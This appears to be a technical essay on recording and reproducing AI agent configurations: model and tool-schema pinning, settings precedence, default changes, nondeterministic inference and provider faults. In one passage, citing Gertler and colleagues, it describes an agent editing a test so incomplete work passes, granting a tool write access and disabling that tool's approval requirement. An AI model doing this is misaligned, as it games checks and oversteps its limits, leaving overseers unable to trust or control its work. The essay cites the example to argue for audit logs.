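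Some developers store the assistant's instructions with a provider and put only an identifier in their own file. OpenAI offered reusable prompt objects for this, then announced in June 2026 that it would shut them down on 30 November and told developers to move the text into their own code. After that date, a file that contained only the identifier would be little help to an auditor. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the full text and its digest with the specification, which is easy because instructions are short.

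A search index is harder to fix to an exact version because it depends on the documents, the way the software cuts them into passages, and a second model, called an embedding model, that turns each passage into a list of numbers. To search by meaning, the software uses the same model to turn the question into numbers, then looks for passages with similar numbers. OpenJarvis has fields for the length and overlap of the passages, but its documentation lists none for the name of the embedding model.

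Like any other name, that one can later point to a different version. Zhou, in *refactor*, a change to Meta's Llama Stack software, noted that the program was supposed to use the embedding model `all-minilm:l6-v2` but downloaded `all-minilm:latest`. The two were identical at the time, but Zhou switched to the specific tag in case `latest` changed. A specific tag is still a weaker guarantee than a digest, but it removes the most likely cause of a change.

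If a provider withdraws an embedding model, a firm may be unable to use an index it still has, because the same model must convert each new question into numbers. Google's `text-embedding-004` reached its shutdown date on 14 January 2026, according to AI Tools History Archive's *AI API deprecations and model retirements*. A firm that had built an index with it would have to build a new one with a different model, and the new index might return different passages for the same question. To reproduce a search, the firm therefore needs copies of the documents and the index, and an embedding model it can run itself.

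### Tools that change after someone approves them

An MCP server publishes each of its tools with a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. Once a person approves the tool, the model can call it. Later releases of the server can change the description or the schema without changing the name.

Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose which shell, the program that interprets commands, would run it. A rule written to block dangerous commands in one shell might miss their equivalents in another, even though a programmer would call the update compatible because every old call still worked. Similarly, a mail tool that gained a "blind copy" argument would let the firm's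 assistant send client mail to people the owner could not see in the visible address lines.

The study compared successive releases of 39 server packages to find out how often such changes occur. It found 1,197 changes to tool schemas. In 580 of them, every old call remained valid, and 412 of those 580 allowed something new. Many additions were harmless, such as a limit on the number of results, but at least 76 affected what the tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran. Two packages accounted for most of the changes that the study's automatic filter flagged as serious, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is across all servers.

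Agent software mostly fails to detect changes to a tool's schema. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products and could determine the behaviour of six, none of which asked the user to approve a tool again when its schema widened. Visual Studio Code, for instance, identifies a tool by its name, so the old approval carries over. One security scanner computed digests only of the tool's description, and gave no warning when only the schema changed.

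Asking for approval again after every change would be safe but tiresome. Across the study's releases, a rule that pinned the whole tool definition would have required 2,004 new approvals, 807 of them only because a description or title was reworded. The rule that Ameur and colleagues propose requires approval only when a tool can accept something new, or when the software can't determine this, and it needed 645. A program can save every version of every schema without asking anyone, so an owner preparing for an audit has no reason to leave small changes out of the records. Gertler and colleagues likewise want developers to keep the actual list of enabled tools with versioned schemas.

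The public MCP registry does not contain this history. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 of its version records in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in them, because the registry has no field for them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or a destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these had only reworded their descriptions, but 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but nothing in the registry or a user's software could distinguish a routine move from a takeover. As a partial defence, the user's software can store the host and the package digest at first use and report any later difference.

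*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also checking every server from time to time. It followed an MCP registry for 89 days and found that watching only the servers that had changed before missed too many outdated descriptions.

A server can change its behavior without changing its schema, so even a perfect record of schemas cannot show that the behavior stayed the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that repeated the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different responses, although no server's recorded version changed. Some changes of this kind may be benign, since a search tool's answers change with its data. If a server runs on the firm's own computer, the owner can preserve the exact code by keeping the package, but for a remote server she can save only the tool list and the responses.

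### Lock files and bills of materials

Digests are awkward to read and edit, so programmers usually keep them in a separate lock file. The main file contains names such as `gemma4:4b-it`. A program looks up what each name currently refers to, then writes the exact versions and digests of the named components and their dependencies to the lock file. Later installations use the lock file, which changes only when someone deliberately updates it. The OpenJarvis documentation describes no field for a digest or a revision, so the accounting firm would have to keep its own lock file beside the specification.

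A bill of materials lists a system's components for people who did not build it, such as buyers or security teams, so it uses a format that works across products. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both now cover AI models and can record any component's supplier, version, licence and digests. For a model, CycloneDX adds a "model card" with the task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX's AI profile has similar fields, including the model type, training settings and a safety risk assessment, and a companion profile describes datasets.

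These fields record where a model came from, which a specification file rarely does. They would also show which components a one-word entry such as `ollama` covers. But a supplier can leave a component off the list, and a signature would not reveal the omission. The lock file and the stored copies are more useful for rebuilding the assistant.

### How often old versions still work

A lock file is useful only if the versions in it still install. Ameur and colleagues provide some evidence that most tool server releases do. They tried to install a sample of 657 releases published between January 2025 and September 2026 to read their schemas, giving each one the supporting packages that were current on its publication date. Of the 657 releases, 604 (92%) installed, started and returned a list of tools.

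That is encouraging for a single server but less so for an assistant with several. If each of five servers had a 92% chance of working, independently of the others, all five would work only about 66% of the time. The rate for an ordinary firm could also be lower than 92%. The study covered popular and official packages, with the popular ones selected partly because they would answer without real login details. It did not cover remote servers. A server that can list its tools may also still fail when it has to use one, for example to send an email.

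Source code also disappears. Kraishan found that of the 17,190 servers with a listed code repository, 2,548 (15%) linked to one that no longer existed at that address, although the registry's oldest record was only eleven months old. An owner who plans to rebuild a tool server from a public address a year later runs a real risk of finding the code gone, and storing a copy of the package avoids most of that risk.

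### Pinning the office assistant's file

Suppose the firm's file contains these five names, shown here in a simplified format. The assistant normally uses a local model and switches to a rented one if the local model is unavailable.

```toml
model        = "gemma4:4b-it"
engine       = "ollama"
fallback     = "claude-sonnet-4-5"
instructions = "prompts/office.md"
mail_tools   = "https://mail.example.com/mcp"
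```

On 1 September the owner could have recorded the following:

| Name in the file | Pinned entry | What the firm can store | Can the firm pin it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gemma4:4b-it` | Digest and quantization level from Ollama's list | The model files | Yes |
| `ollama` | Release number and digest of the installer | The installer | Yes |
| `prompts/office.md` | Digest of the text | The text | Yes |
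| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Nothing but the name | Weights only, until retirement |
| `https://mail.example.com/mcp` | Digest of the tool list and schemas | The tool list | Description only, not behaviour |

The owner can fix the first three entries herself with perhaps an hour's work and some disk space. But the operators of the rented model and the mail server control what runs behind those names. She could remove both weaknesses by choosing a second local model and a mail server that she installs herself, though the company that carries her mail could still change its own systems.

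If the local model wrote the reply of 17 September, she can load the same weights in the same engine with the same instructions. If the fallback wrote it, she can identify the model exactly but can no longer run it through Anthropic. The lock file does not show which model wrote the reply, because that depended on whether Ollama was working when the client's message arrived.

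## Recording the settings that took effect

An auditor needs a record of which assistant ran, because one unchanged specification file can produce several different assistants. A program that builds an agent starts from its own defaults and replaces some of them with values from the file. It may then replace some of those with values from the computer, an administrator or the command that started it. What happened after the program read the file partly determined which model answered the client on 17 September, and the same is true of many other settings.

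### The order in which settings apply

The loading code printed in OpenJarvis' *config* first inspects the computer's processor, memory and graphics chip, and chooses an engine to suit them. It gives every other setting a built-in default. Then it looks for a specification file at a path supplied by the calling program, or else at the path in the environment variable `OPENJARVIS_CONFIG` (a named value that the operating system passes to programs), or else in a standard place in the user's home folder. Values in the file replace the defaults.

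If no file exists at the chosen path, the code uses the defaults and reports no error. The accounting firm's assistant could therefore start without any of the owner's instructions because of a spelling mistake in the environment variable.

Settings can change after the file is loaded. A command-line option overrides the engine set in the file, and a program can override the temperature or the output length for a single call. If the chosen engine does not respond, OpenJarvis tries its other engines and uses one that works. One of these connects to cloud services, so OpenJarvis could send a client's mail to an outside company if Ollama crashed and the owner had also set up the cloud engine.

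Hardware matters most when the file doesn't name an engine. The same file then runs on Ollama on a computer with an NVIDIA gaming card, on vLLM with an NVIDIA data-centre card, and on llama.cpp with no graphics chip. On a Mac, OpenJarvis' code picks MLX, Apple's software for running models, but its configuration reference lists Ollama.

Which agent runs can also depend on how the owner starts the assistant. The Mac Mini file discussed earlier selects the "simple" agent, which answers once. But the command `jarvis serve`, which lets other programs send requests to the assistant, reads its agent from a separate setting. The printed file doesn't include that setting, which defaults to "orchestrator", an agent that can make several rounds of tool calls.

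Other products apply their layers in a different order. According to its developer, Nous Research, Hermes Agent gives the configuration file precedence in any conflict over a setting that isn't secret. An administrator can also fix values that ordinary users cannot override. In ZeroClaw (2026), another agent program, an environment variable that names the model provider always overrides the file. An auditor who finds different providers in a file and an environment variable needs to know the product's rule to tell which one the assistant used.

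### Filling in the Mac Mini file

This table shows the main settings for the Mac Mini file when someone starts the assistant with an ordinary command and no overrides.

| Setting | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `gemma4:4b-it` | File |
| Maximum output | 4,096 tokens | File (the default is 1,024) |
| Temperature | 0.7 | Default |
| Top-p | 0.9 | Default |
| Top-k | 40 | Default |
| Context window | 8,192 tokens | Code that calls Ollama |
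| Separate "thinking" step | Off | Code that calls Ollama |
| Engine | Ollama | File |
| Engine's address | This computer, or another | `OLLAMA_HOST` variable, then default |
| Agent | Simple | File |
| System prompt | Empty | Default |
| Stored documents added to each query | Up to 5 passages, 2,048 tokens | Default |
| Learning | Off | File |
| Trace recording | Off | Default |
| Confirmation before tool use | On, unless the unprinted security section changes it | Default |

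Top-p and top-k both limit which tokens the model may choose next. A top-k of 40 allows only the 40 most likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.9 allows only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. But the rows for these two settings may not match what the model received. The code printed in OpenJarvis' *ollama* for streaming, where the answer arrives piece by piece, sends Ollama the temperature and the output limit but not top-p or top-k. Ollama accepts a top-p value with each request, so OpenJarvis could send one. Without these settings, Ollama would presumably use its own values, and a record copied from OpenJarvis' settings would then be wrong in the same way as the temperature logs that Khatchadourian found.

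The code also adds a context window of 8,192 tokens, a setting the configuration reference doesn't list. The window has to hold both what the model reads and what it writes. If a reply used its full 4,096 tokens, only 4,096 would remain for the instructions, the tool descriptions, up to 2,048 tokens of stored documents and the client's message. A long email thread might not fit, and the owner could not learn this from her file.

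Even the list of tools can change during a run. If Ollama rejects a request that includes tools, the code sends the request again without them. The assistant might then answer a question about a fee without being able to check the client's folder.

The engine's address could matter for privacy. The printed file gives no address for Ollama, so the code checks the variable `OLLAMA_HOST` and then falls back on the usual local address. If someone had set that variable to another machine, the assistant would send client mail there while the file still described a local set-up.

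By default, OpenJarvis's telemetry records the model, engine, timing, token counts and cost of every model call in a database on the same computer. If the firm's assistant ran on OpenJarvis, this database could show whether the local model or the rented one wrote the reply of 17 September, even with trace recording off. Its documented contents do not include the temperature or the instructions.

### When a default changes

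Suppose a later release of OpenJarvis lowered the default temperature from 0.7 to 0.2. The Mac Mini file and its digest would stay the same, but the assistant would write differently. The software divides the model's scores for possible tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, the less likely one has probability 1/(1 + e^(1/*T*)) at temperature *T*, which is about 19% at 0.7 and 0.7% at 0.2. An owner who loaded the September file in the new release would get an assistant that hardly ever chose the less likely token, and might conclude that the September assistant could not have chosen it either.

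Actual changes to defaults have been larger. Vstorm, a software company, makes pydantic-deep, a Python package for building agents on top of Pydantic's library. In *Pydantic Deep Agents 0.3.3*, Włodarczyk announced a release that turned persistent memory on by default, raised the default reasoning effort from off to "high", and gave the agent's helpers file access and web search. An agent whose file did not mention memory would have run without persistent memory before this release and with it afterward. For the accounting firm, that setting determines whether notes about one client can reach the model while it writes to another.

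A default can also remove abilities. According to Anthropic's *Configuration changelog* (2026), the Claude Desktop release of 7 July 2026 turned desktop extensions off by default, so they stopped loading unless someone had explicitly enabled them. A release five days earlier removed the setting `disableDefaultPlugins`, so that line now has no effect in any file that still contains it. Anthropic publishes these changes by release, so an auditor who knows the release number can look them up.

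Having no default for an important setting can prevent some of this. LangChain's deepagents, a similar package, once used Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the developer named no model, according to its documentation. In *get_default_model*, the default is Claude Sonnet 4.6. LangChain has since deprecated the default, plans to remove it in version 1.0.0, and tells developers to name a model.

An owner can also write the defaults into her file. OpenJarvis can generate a long file that does this for some settings, such as `temperature = 0.7`. But it writes `# top_p = 0.9` as a comment, which the software ignores. If a later release changed the default top-p, the comment would still show 0.9, and a reader could easily mistake it for the current value.

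### What a saved file leaves out

Vstorm's package can also work in the other direction and save an agent's settings to a file. It saves only values that differ from the defaults. Vstorm's *Agent Spec (YAML/JSON)* has an example that saves three settings: the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, memory switched on, and a folder for the memory. The same page lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and memory switched on as the defaults. By its own rule, then, the saved file should contain one line:

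```yaml
memory_dir: .pydantic-deep
```

The file doesn't record the model the developer chose. Vstorm's *Agent API* gives the default model as Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because it describes a different release. Someone who loaded the one-line file in a release with that default would get a different model from the one the developer had saved. A file of this kind also cannot show whether the owner accepted a default deliberately or never considered the setting. That matters if she has to show that she meant the assistant to ask before sending mail.

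When a program loads the file, it can pass in overrides, which take precedence over the file's values. Some settings can only be passed in this way because they are working code or live connections, which a text file cannot hold. They include custom tools, the storage system for the agent's files, and hooks, which are commands or functions that run before or after a tool call. Vstorm's *Agent Spec API* warns that the save function silently leaves these settings out.

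For the accounting firm, those could be the settings that matter most. If the owner's programmer had written a hook that checked each outgoing message for another client's fee, the saved file would not mention it. By default, the software gives the agent a tool for running commands only if the storage system is a sandbox, and an auditor could not tell from the file whether the agent had that tool.

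### Eight components and five records

A full record should follow the functions of the harness, because file formats have fields for only some of them. Gertler and colleagues propose eight components, each with its own mandatory entry. For the office assistant, the entries would cover the following:

| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the assistant divides up a task and when it stops |
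| Context and memory | Which messages and notes reach the model, and what it keeps |
| Tool and action interfaces | The mail tools in use and their schemas |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions, such as how to word a reply about fees |
| Sandboxing | The folders and network addresses it can reach |
| Permission model | Which replies it may send without asking |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on a draft, and the logs that it leaves |
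| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Retries, time limits and recovery after a crash |

The paper includes a component only if it recurs across systems, can fail separately from the others, and could plausibly affect the agent's capabilities, safety, cost or auditability. Instructions and context, for example, are both text that the model reads, but they can fail separately. An outdated note can mislead an assistant that has sound instructions, and an assistant with the right notes can fail if its instructions leave out the procedure. The evidence for the list comes from coding agents. The paper calls its use elsewhere a hypothesis, which still needs testing in cases such as office assistants.

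The proposal then separates a release, the version that a developer ships, from a run, one period of use. It asks for five records:

1. What the developer shipped, including the model.
2. Which parts may change afterwards, which may not, and who can authorise a change.
3. The configuration in place when a run begins.
4. Each material change during the run, with the old and new values, who asked for it, who authorised it, how long it lasted and any reversal.
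5. The configuration and the outcome when the run ends.

The paper treats the first two records as the minimum for most governance purposes. They are enough when the harness cannot change and nobody has overridden its settings, because the configuration at the start of a run is then the same as the one that shipped. This might be true of a vending-machine assistant with fixed instructions. The accounting firm's assistant needs at least the third record, even if its software never changed, because the owner chose the model and wrote the instructions herself.

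The fourth is needed when settings can change during a run. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool write permission, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each step might look minor alone. A snapshot taken before the run would contain none of these changes, and one taken afterwards would not show their order or who had asked for them.

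The paper illustrates the format by filling it in for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and marks the three run-level records as "not natively emitted". Someone could reconstruct part of the record of changes from Claude Code's session logs, permission events and lists of edited lines, but there is no dedicated log with the requester, the authorisation and any reversal. The entry is weaker evidence than a test of the product because it describes a hypothetical configuration and relies on public documentation. It covers version 2.0, from September 2025, so a later version may record more.

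Some programs write a log at start-up, but it may not include the settings an auditor needs. Each time ZeroClaw starts, it logs a "resolved config" made up of the file's path, the workspace, the source and whether the program had initialised. This would help the owner find the right file, but it includes none of the values set in that file.

### A plan that records what each run received

Researchers who experiment on agents have a strong reason to record effective settings, since an unnoticed difference between two runs can spoil the comparison. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a program for changing one part of a harness at a time and measuring the effect. The researcher writes a complete baseline configuration and a set of conditions that each override part of it. TRACE resolves these into a versioned plan before starting the runs.

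TRACE uses a single fixed release of Pi, an open-source harness. By default, Pi searches the computer for instruction files, extensions and skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. TRACE turns this search off so that the researcher's own set-up cannot leak into an experiment, and it records what each session loads. Each run also gets a new temporary folder.

During a run, TRACE saves the system prompt, the tool definitions, the full text assembled for each call to the model, and the request as the software sent it to the provider. The saved request would have exposed the missing temperature in Khatchadourian's runs and the missing top-p in OpenJarvis' streaming code, because it contains only the settings the software actually sent.

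TRACE also records both the model name it requested and the name the provider reports. Hagar explains that a requested name may not refer to a stable model. If the firm requested an alias and the provider reported a dated snapshot, the log would identify the model version with no extra work, though the firm would still have to trust the provider's report.

Hagar's main experiment shows that even a small setting can matter. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same search results every time. In some runs, the harness inserted a message, hidden from the user, that contained one or two sentences of "memory" about them. A sentence naming a publisher that the user liked to read raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised the share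 of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited an article with a false or conspiratorial claim from 24% to 54%. A sentence about a houseplant had no detectable effect. A record for the office assistant should therefore include the memory notes that reached the model, because "memory: on" would describe every condition except the control.

Hagar acknowledges that the effects might differ in commercial products such as Claude Code, which TRACE does not reproduce, and that real memories build up over many conversations. TRACE can describe an experiment completely because it controls the run from the start, but an auditor cannot use it to recover the settings of an assistant that someone else ran in September.

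### What the run-start record should contain

The accounting firm could make its own run-start record with a short program that reads the settings after loading and before the first message. Part of an invented record might look like this:

The record of a run lists its start time, the command that started it, the computer, the spec file with its digest, and the software with its release number. For example, a record might show that `jarvis serve` was started at 09:14:02 (UTC+2) on 17 September 2026 on a Mac Mini M4 with 24 GB, using OpenJarvis and the spec file `office.toml`.

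[temperature]
value  = 0.7
source = "default"

[agent]
value  = "orchestrator"
source = "default for jarvis serve"

[mail_password]
value   = "withheld"
source  = "environment variable MAIL_PASSWORD"
account = "office@example.com"
```

Rebuilding the assistant requires each setting's value, and the setting's source helps to show who was responsible for it. The full record should cover all eight components, including the text of the instructions and notes, the tool schemas, the approval rules and any hooks or custom tools that the file cannot hold. It should also include the first request as sent, so that auditors can identify settings the software never sent.

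An assistant that runs continuously might start on 1 September and not restart for weeks, so a record made at startup would be little help in determining its settings on the 17th. The simplest solution is to treat each incoming message as a new run and record the settings again. Most records would be identical to the one before, so the software could store a reference to the earlier copy and write out only the differences. A switch from the local model to the rented one would appear as a difference at the message where it happened.

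The record must not contain passwords or access keys, because the owner may have to give it to an auditor or a client's lawyer. OpenJarvis's email settings include a password field, so the specification file may contain a password. For several messaging services, the generated file suggests using an environment variable instead. Claude Desktop also accepts a helper script that supplies the key when the program needs it. With either method, the file and the record can name the variable or script without including the secret.

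The recording program should therefore save only the environment variables that affect the assistant, since a copy of all of them would probably include keys. A request to a model provider usually carries the key in a header and the instructions and settings in the body, so the program can save the body and drop the header. In place of a password, it should save the account name rather than a digest of the password. Anyone with the digest could compute the digests of common passwords until one matched. The account name is safer, and the auditor may need it to know which mailbox the assistant could open.

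## Running the same file again

Suppose the accounting firm's owner kept everything she could: the September file, copies of what it names, and a record of the settings in force on the 17th. If she rebuilds the assistant in December and gives it the client's message, it may still write a different reply. The framework that reads the file, the arithmetic inside the engine, the provider's servers and the contents of the mailbox can each change the reply, and a specification file fixes none of them completely.

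### One file, four frameworks

Oracle ran the most direct test of reusing a file. Amini and colleagues wrote agents in Open Agent Specification and ran each file with the same tools on four frameworks (libraries that supply an agent's loop). Oracle's framework, WayFlow, reads the format directly, while LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI need an adapter that translates the file into their components.

The agents took three tests. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 factual questions, which the agents could look up on the web. BIRD-SQL has 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing a database query. In the retail part of τ²-Bench, the agent serves a customer, played by GPT-4.1, and has at most 40 steps to finish. These are the percentage scores for the ReAct agents, with the average time per question or task:

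| Framework | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 mini | SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B | BIRD-SQL, GPT-4.1 | τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 | τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WayFlow | 79.0 (6.2 s) | 79.2 (4.6 s) | 54.1 (7.2 s) | 64.7 (43.0 s) | 60.1 (40.9 s) |
| LangGraph | 75.5 (4.6 s) | 77.6 (4.1 s) | 53.7 (5.7 s) | 71.5 (37.5 s) | 60.7 (38.4 s) |
| AutoGen | 67.9 (4.6 s) | 54.9 (3.4 s) | 54.1 (6.1 s) | 73.5 (55.5 s) | 58.3 (47.4 s) |
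| CrewAI | 81.1 (7.2 s) | 82.3 (8.1 s) | 54.3 (12.2 s) | 62.5 (62.7 s) | 51.5 (56.1 s) |

With Llama 3.3 70B, the same SimpleQA agent scored 82.3% on CrewAI and 54.9% on AutoGen. On 1,000 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. CrewAI had the best SimpleQA scores and the worst τ²-Bench scores, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for a change of framework. The framework can matter more than the model. On τ²-Bench, replacing GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini in WayFlow lowered the score by 4.6 points, while keeping GPT-4.1 and moving from AutoGen to CrewAI lowered it by 11.

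The BIRD-SQL scores lie within 0.6 points of each other, but this is weak evidence of portability. GPT-4.1 scored 54.4% on the same questions with a single call and no tools, so the agent loop added nothing on this test and the frameworks had little opportunity to differ in score. CrewAI still took about twice as long as LangGraph, so a time limit that never mattered in one framework could end runs early in another.

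Amini and colleagues attribute the τ²-Bench differences to text and requests that the file doesn't contain. Each framework wraps the system prompt in its own instructions and has its own way of asking the model to use a tool. AutoGen also lacked a tool-calling method that the other frameworks could use with the Llama model, and CrewAI needed extra directives to turn the agent's definition into a task.

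The researchers also wrote flows, the charts of fixed steps described earlier, but only WayFlow and LangGraph could run them. If the accounting firm had put its approval step in a flow, it would have had to rewrite that step, the part of the file an auditor most wants to see, to move to CrewAI or AutoGen.

Every framework produced a working agent, so "define once, run anywhere" fairly describes loading an ordinary agent. The paper also presents the results as confirming "consistent behavior", but the slogan describes the agents' behavior poorly. The agents attempted the τ²-Bench tasks several times, but the paper gives standard deviations only for how long the tasks took, so readers can't tell how much scores vary from run to run when nothing changes. The smaller gaps in score could be due to this variation, though the 27-point gap probably isn't.

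Anyone who rebuilds an agent needs to know which framework and adapter ran it, and which version of each. The framework may no longer be supported. Amini and colleagues mention that Microsoft has deprecated AutoGen in favour of its Agent Framework, and they offer portable files as a remedy for such cases. A portable file would save the owner from rewriting the assistant, but running it on a new framework would mean testing a different assistant from the original.

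### Why temperature zero can give different answers

The output can vary even if the owner uses the same framework, model and engine and sets the temperature to zero, so that the engine always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits. If a computer kept only three, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come out as 1,250, because 1,253.4 has too many digits. This rounding means that the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary software, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives zero, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In one demonstration, the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

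Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results matched to the last bit. This contradicts many engineers' explanation that outputs differ between runs because the processor's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

The variation comes from batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but with a small one, the software may split each row among several cores to keep them all busy, then combine the partial sums. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. A client's message could therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at a busy hour than at night. The server would give identical results if it received the same set of requests again, but a customer can't control what other users send.

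These differences are tiny, and usually the same token still has the highest score. But if two tokens are almost tied, rounding can reverse their order, and the model then continues from different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

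An agent can turn such a small difference into a large one. If the changed token is part of a search term, the search returns a different document, and the rest of the run depends on it.

The Mac Mini file shown earlier leaves the temperature at 0.7, so the engine also picks tokens partly at random. Suppose a second run had a 95% chance of choosing the same token at each step. The chance of it reproducing a 200-token reply exactly would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

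### Deterministic modes and their cost

Engine developers can remove the effect of batching by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With a batch-invariant engine, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers matched, but the engine ran more slowly. In a separate test with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, producing 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds, up from 26. An improved batch-invariant version took 42 seconds.

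SGLang, an open-source engine, added a deterministic mode soon afterwards. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, which varied how the engine grouped requests. In one test, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs to the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode supports three routines for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. It was 34% slower on average with two of them and 45% to 55% slower with the third.

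At its release, the SGLang mode worked only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and on at most two processors. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

The mode also covers random sampling. The engine adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is as likely to be chosen as in ordinary sampling. SGLang computes the random numbers from a seed sent with the request, so the same request and seed give the same token even at a temperature above zero. An owner who wants exact replay therefore has to save the seed for every call, and the Mac Mini file doesn't set one.

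vLLM has a similar mode, still in beta. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for the mode, limited it to NVIDIA's H-series and B-series data-centre processors. The current version also covers older NVIDIA processors and some from AMD and Intel. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including some that use only part of their weights for each token. Their list does not include Qwen3.5, the model in the workstation file shown earlier, though they note that other models may work. They warn that the mode may reduce speed but give no figure.

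Outside tests give some reason for caution. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's initial code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model the developers had claimed success with, and the code has changed since. In 2026 monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, examined a vLLM test that sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 processors even with the mode on. The test requires identical output from ordinary generation and a faster method in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. An owner who depends on exact replay should repeat a few requests under different loads on her own hardware before relying on the setting.

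She also needs to record the setting outside the specification file. vLLM users turn the mode on with the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT`, and the documented OpenJarvis format has no field for it. Two assistants could therefore have identical files even though only one of them can replay exactly.

The accounting firm's local model is an easier case, because it needs no special mode if Ollama handles one request at a time. A new computer or a new release of the engine could still change the rounding.

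### Changes behind a hosted model's name

A firm that rents its model cannot choose the provider's engine settings and usually cannot tell when they change. Such changes can lower the quality of the model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that did this to Claude during August and early September.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after an unrelated change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some servers, which occasionally caused the engine to choose tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.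 A software change deployed around the same time exposed a compiler fault that could make the engine discard the most likely token.

None of these faults involved a new model name or new weights, and a customer's specification file would have been the same before, during and after them. The faults also affected some customers more than others. Once the routing error had sent a customer to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so one customer could receive a series of poor answers while another noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

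If the accounting firm's fallback model had answered a client during such a fault, an assistant rebuilt after the repair might answer well every time. The owner might then wrongly blame her own instructions or decide that the client was mistaken. To judge whether the provider's fault played a part, she would need the exact time of the request, ideally with the provider's identifier for it, and the provider's account of faults on that day. In *Position*, a paper on scientific research by AI agents, Mo (2026) asks researchers to record the address of the model service and the date they used it, because providers can change a service without notice. A date would not be precise enough for the August faults, because the share of misrouted requests varied by the hour.

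### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A customer can check for some hidden changes to a model by sending it a fixed set of prompts many times, saving the answers, and repeating this later. She then tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Comparing one old answer with one new one would not show whether the model had changed, because an unchanged model can also answer the same prompt differently.

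Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a formal version in *Model Equality Testing*. Their test compares how similar the answers are within each collection with how similar they are between the two. It then shuffles the old and new labels many times, recalculating the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the sources probably differ. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations they tried, which included quantization. They then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

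That comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama and produce reference answers. For a closed model, the customer's only reference is the service's earlier answers, so the accounting firm would have had to save a set of them in September.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that text-based tests need many queries and can miss subtle substitutions. A substitution or fault may also affect only some requests. If a fault hit 0.8% of requests at random, a customer who sent 100 test requests would have about a 45% chance of never encountering it (0.992^100). Some services return the probability of each token, which gives more information per request. But batching also changes these probabilities slightly, so the customer has to know how much they vary on an unchanged service before she can interpret a small shift.

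Passing a test in December would be mild evidence that the service had stayed the same since the reference answers were recorded, but it could not rule out a fault that began and ended in between.

### The mailbox has changed too

Even a model that replays exactly needs the same input to produce the same answer, and an agent gets much of its input from its tools. The firm's mailbox in December contains messages that did not exist on 17 September, including the disputed reply and the client's complaint. An assistant that looks up recent correspondence before it answers would read both. It might then take special care over fees, and the owner could wrongly conclude that it had always done so.

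Web pages raise the same problem. LiveResearchBench, one of the tests Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, requires live web searches, so an agent's score could change later even if the agent stays the same. The SimpleQA agents in the Oracle experiment also used a web tool, and any difference in the web results each framework received would be part of the measured gap.

Benchmark designers can avoid some of this by simulating the environment. τ²-Bench supplies its own retail tools, so each attempt can begin from the same orders and customers. The conversation can still vary, because another model plays the customer and may word its requests differently each time.

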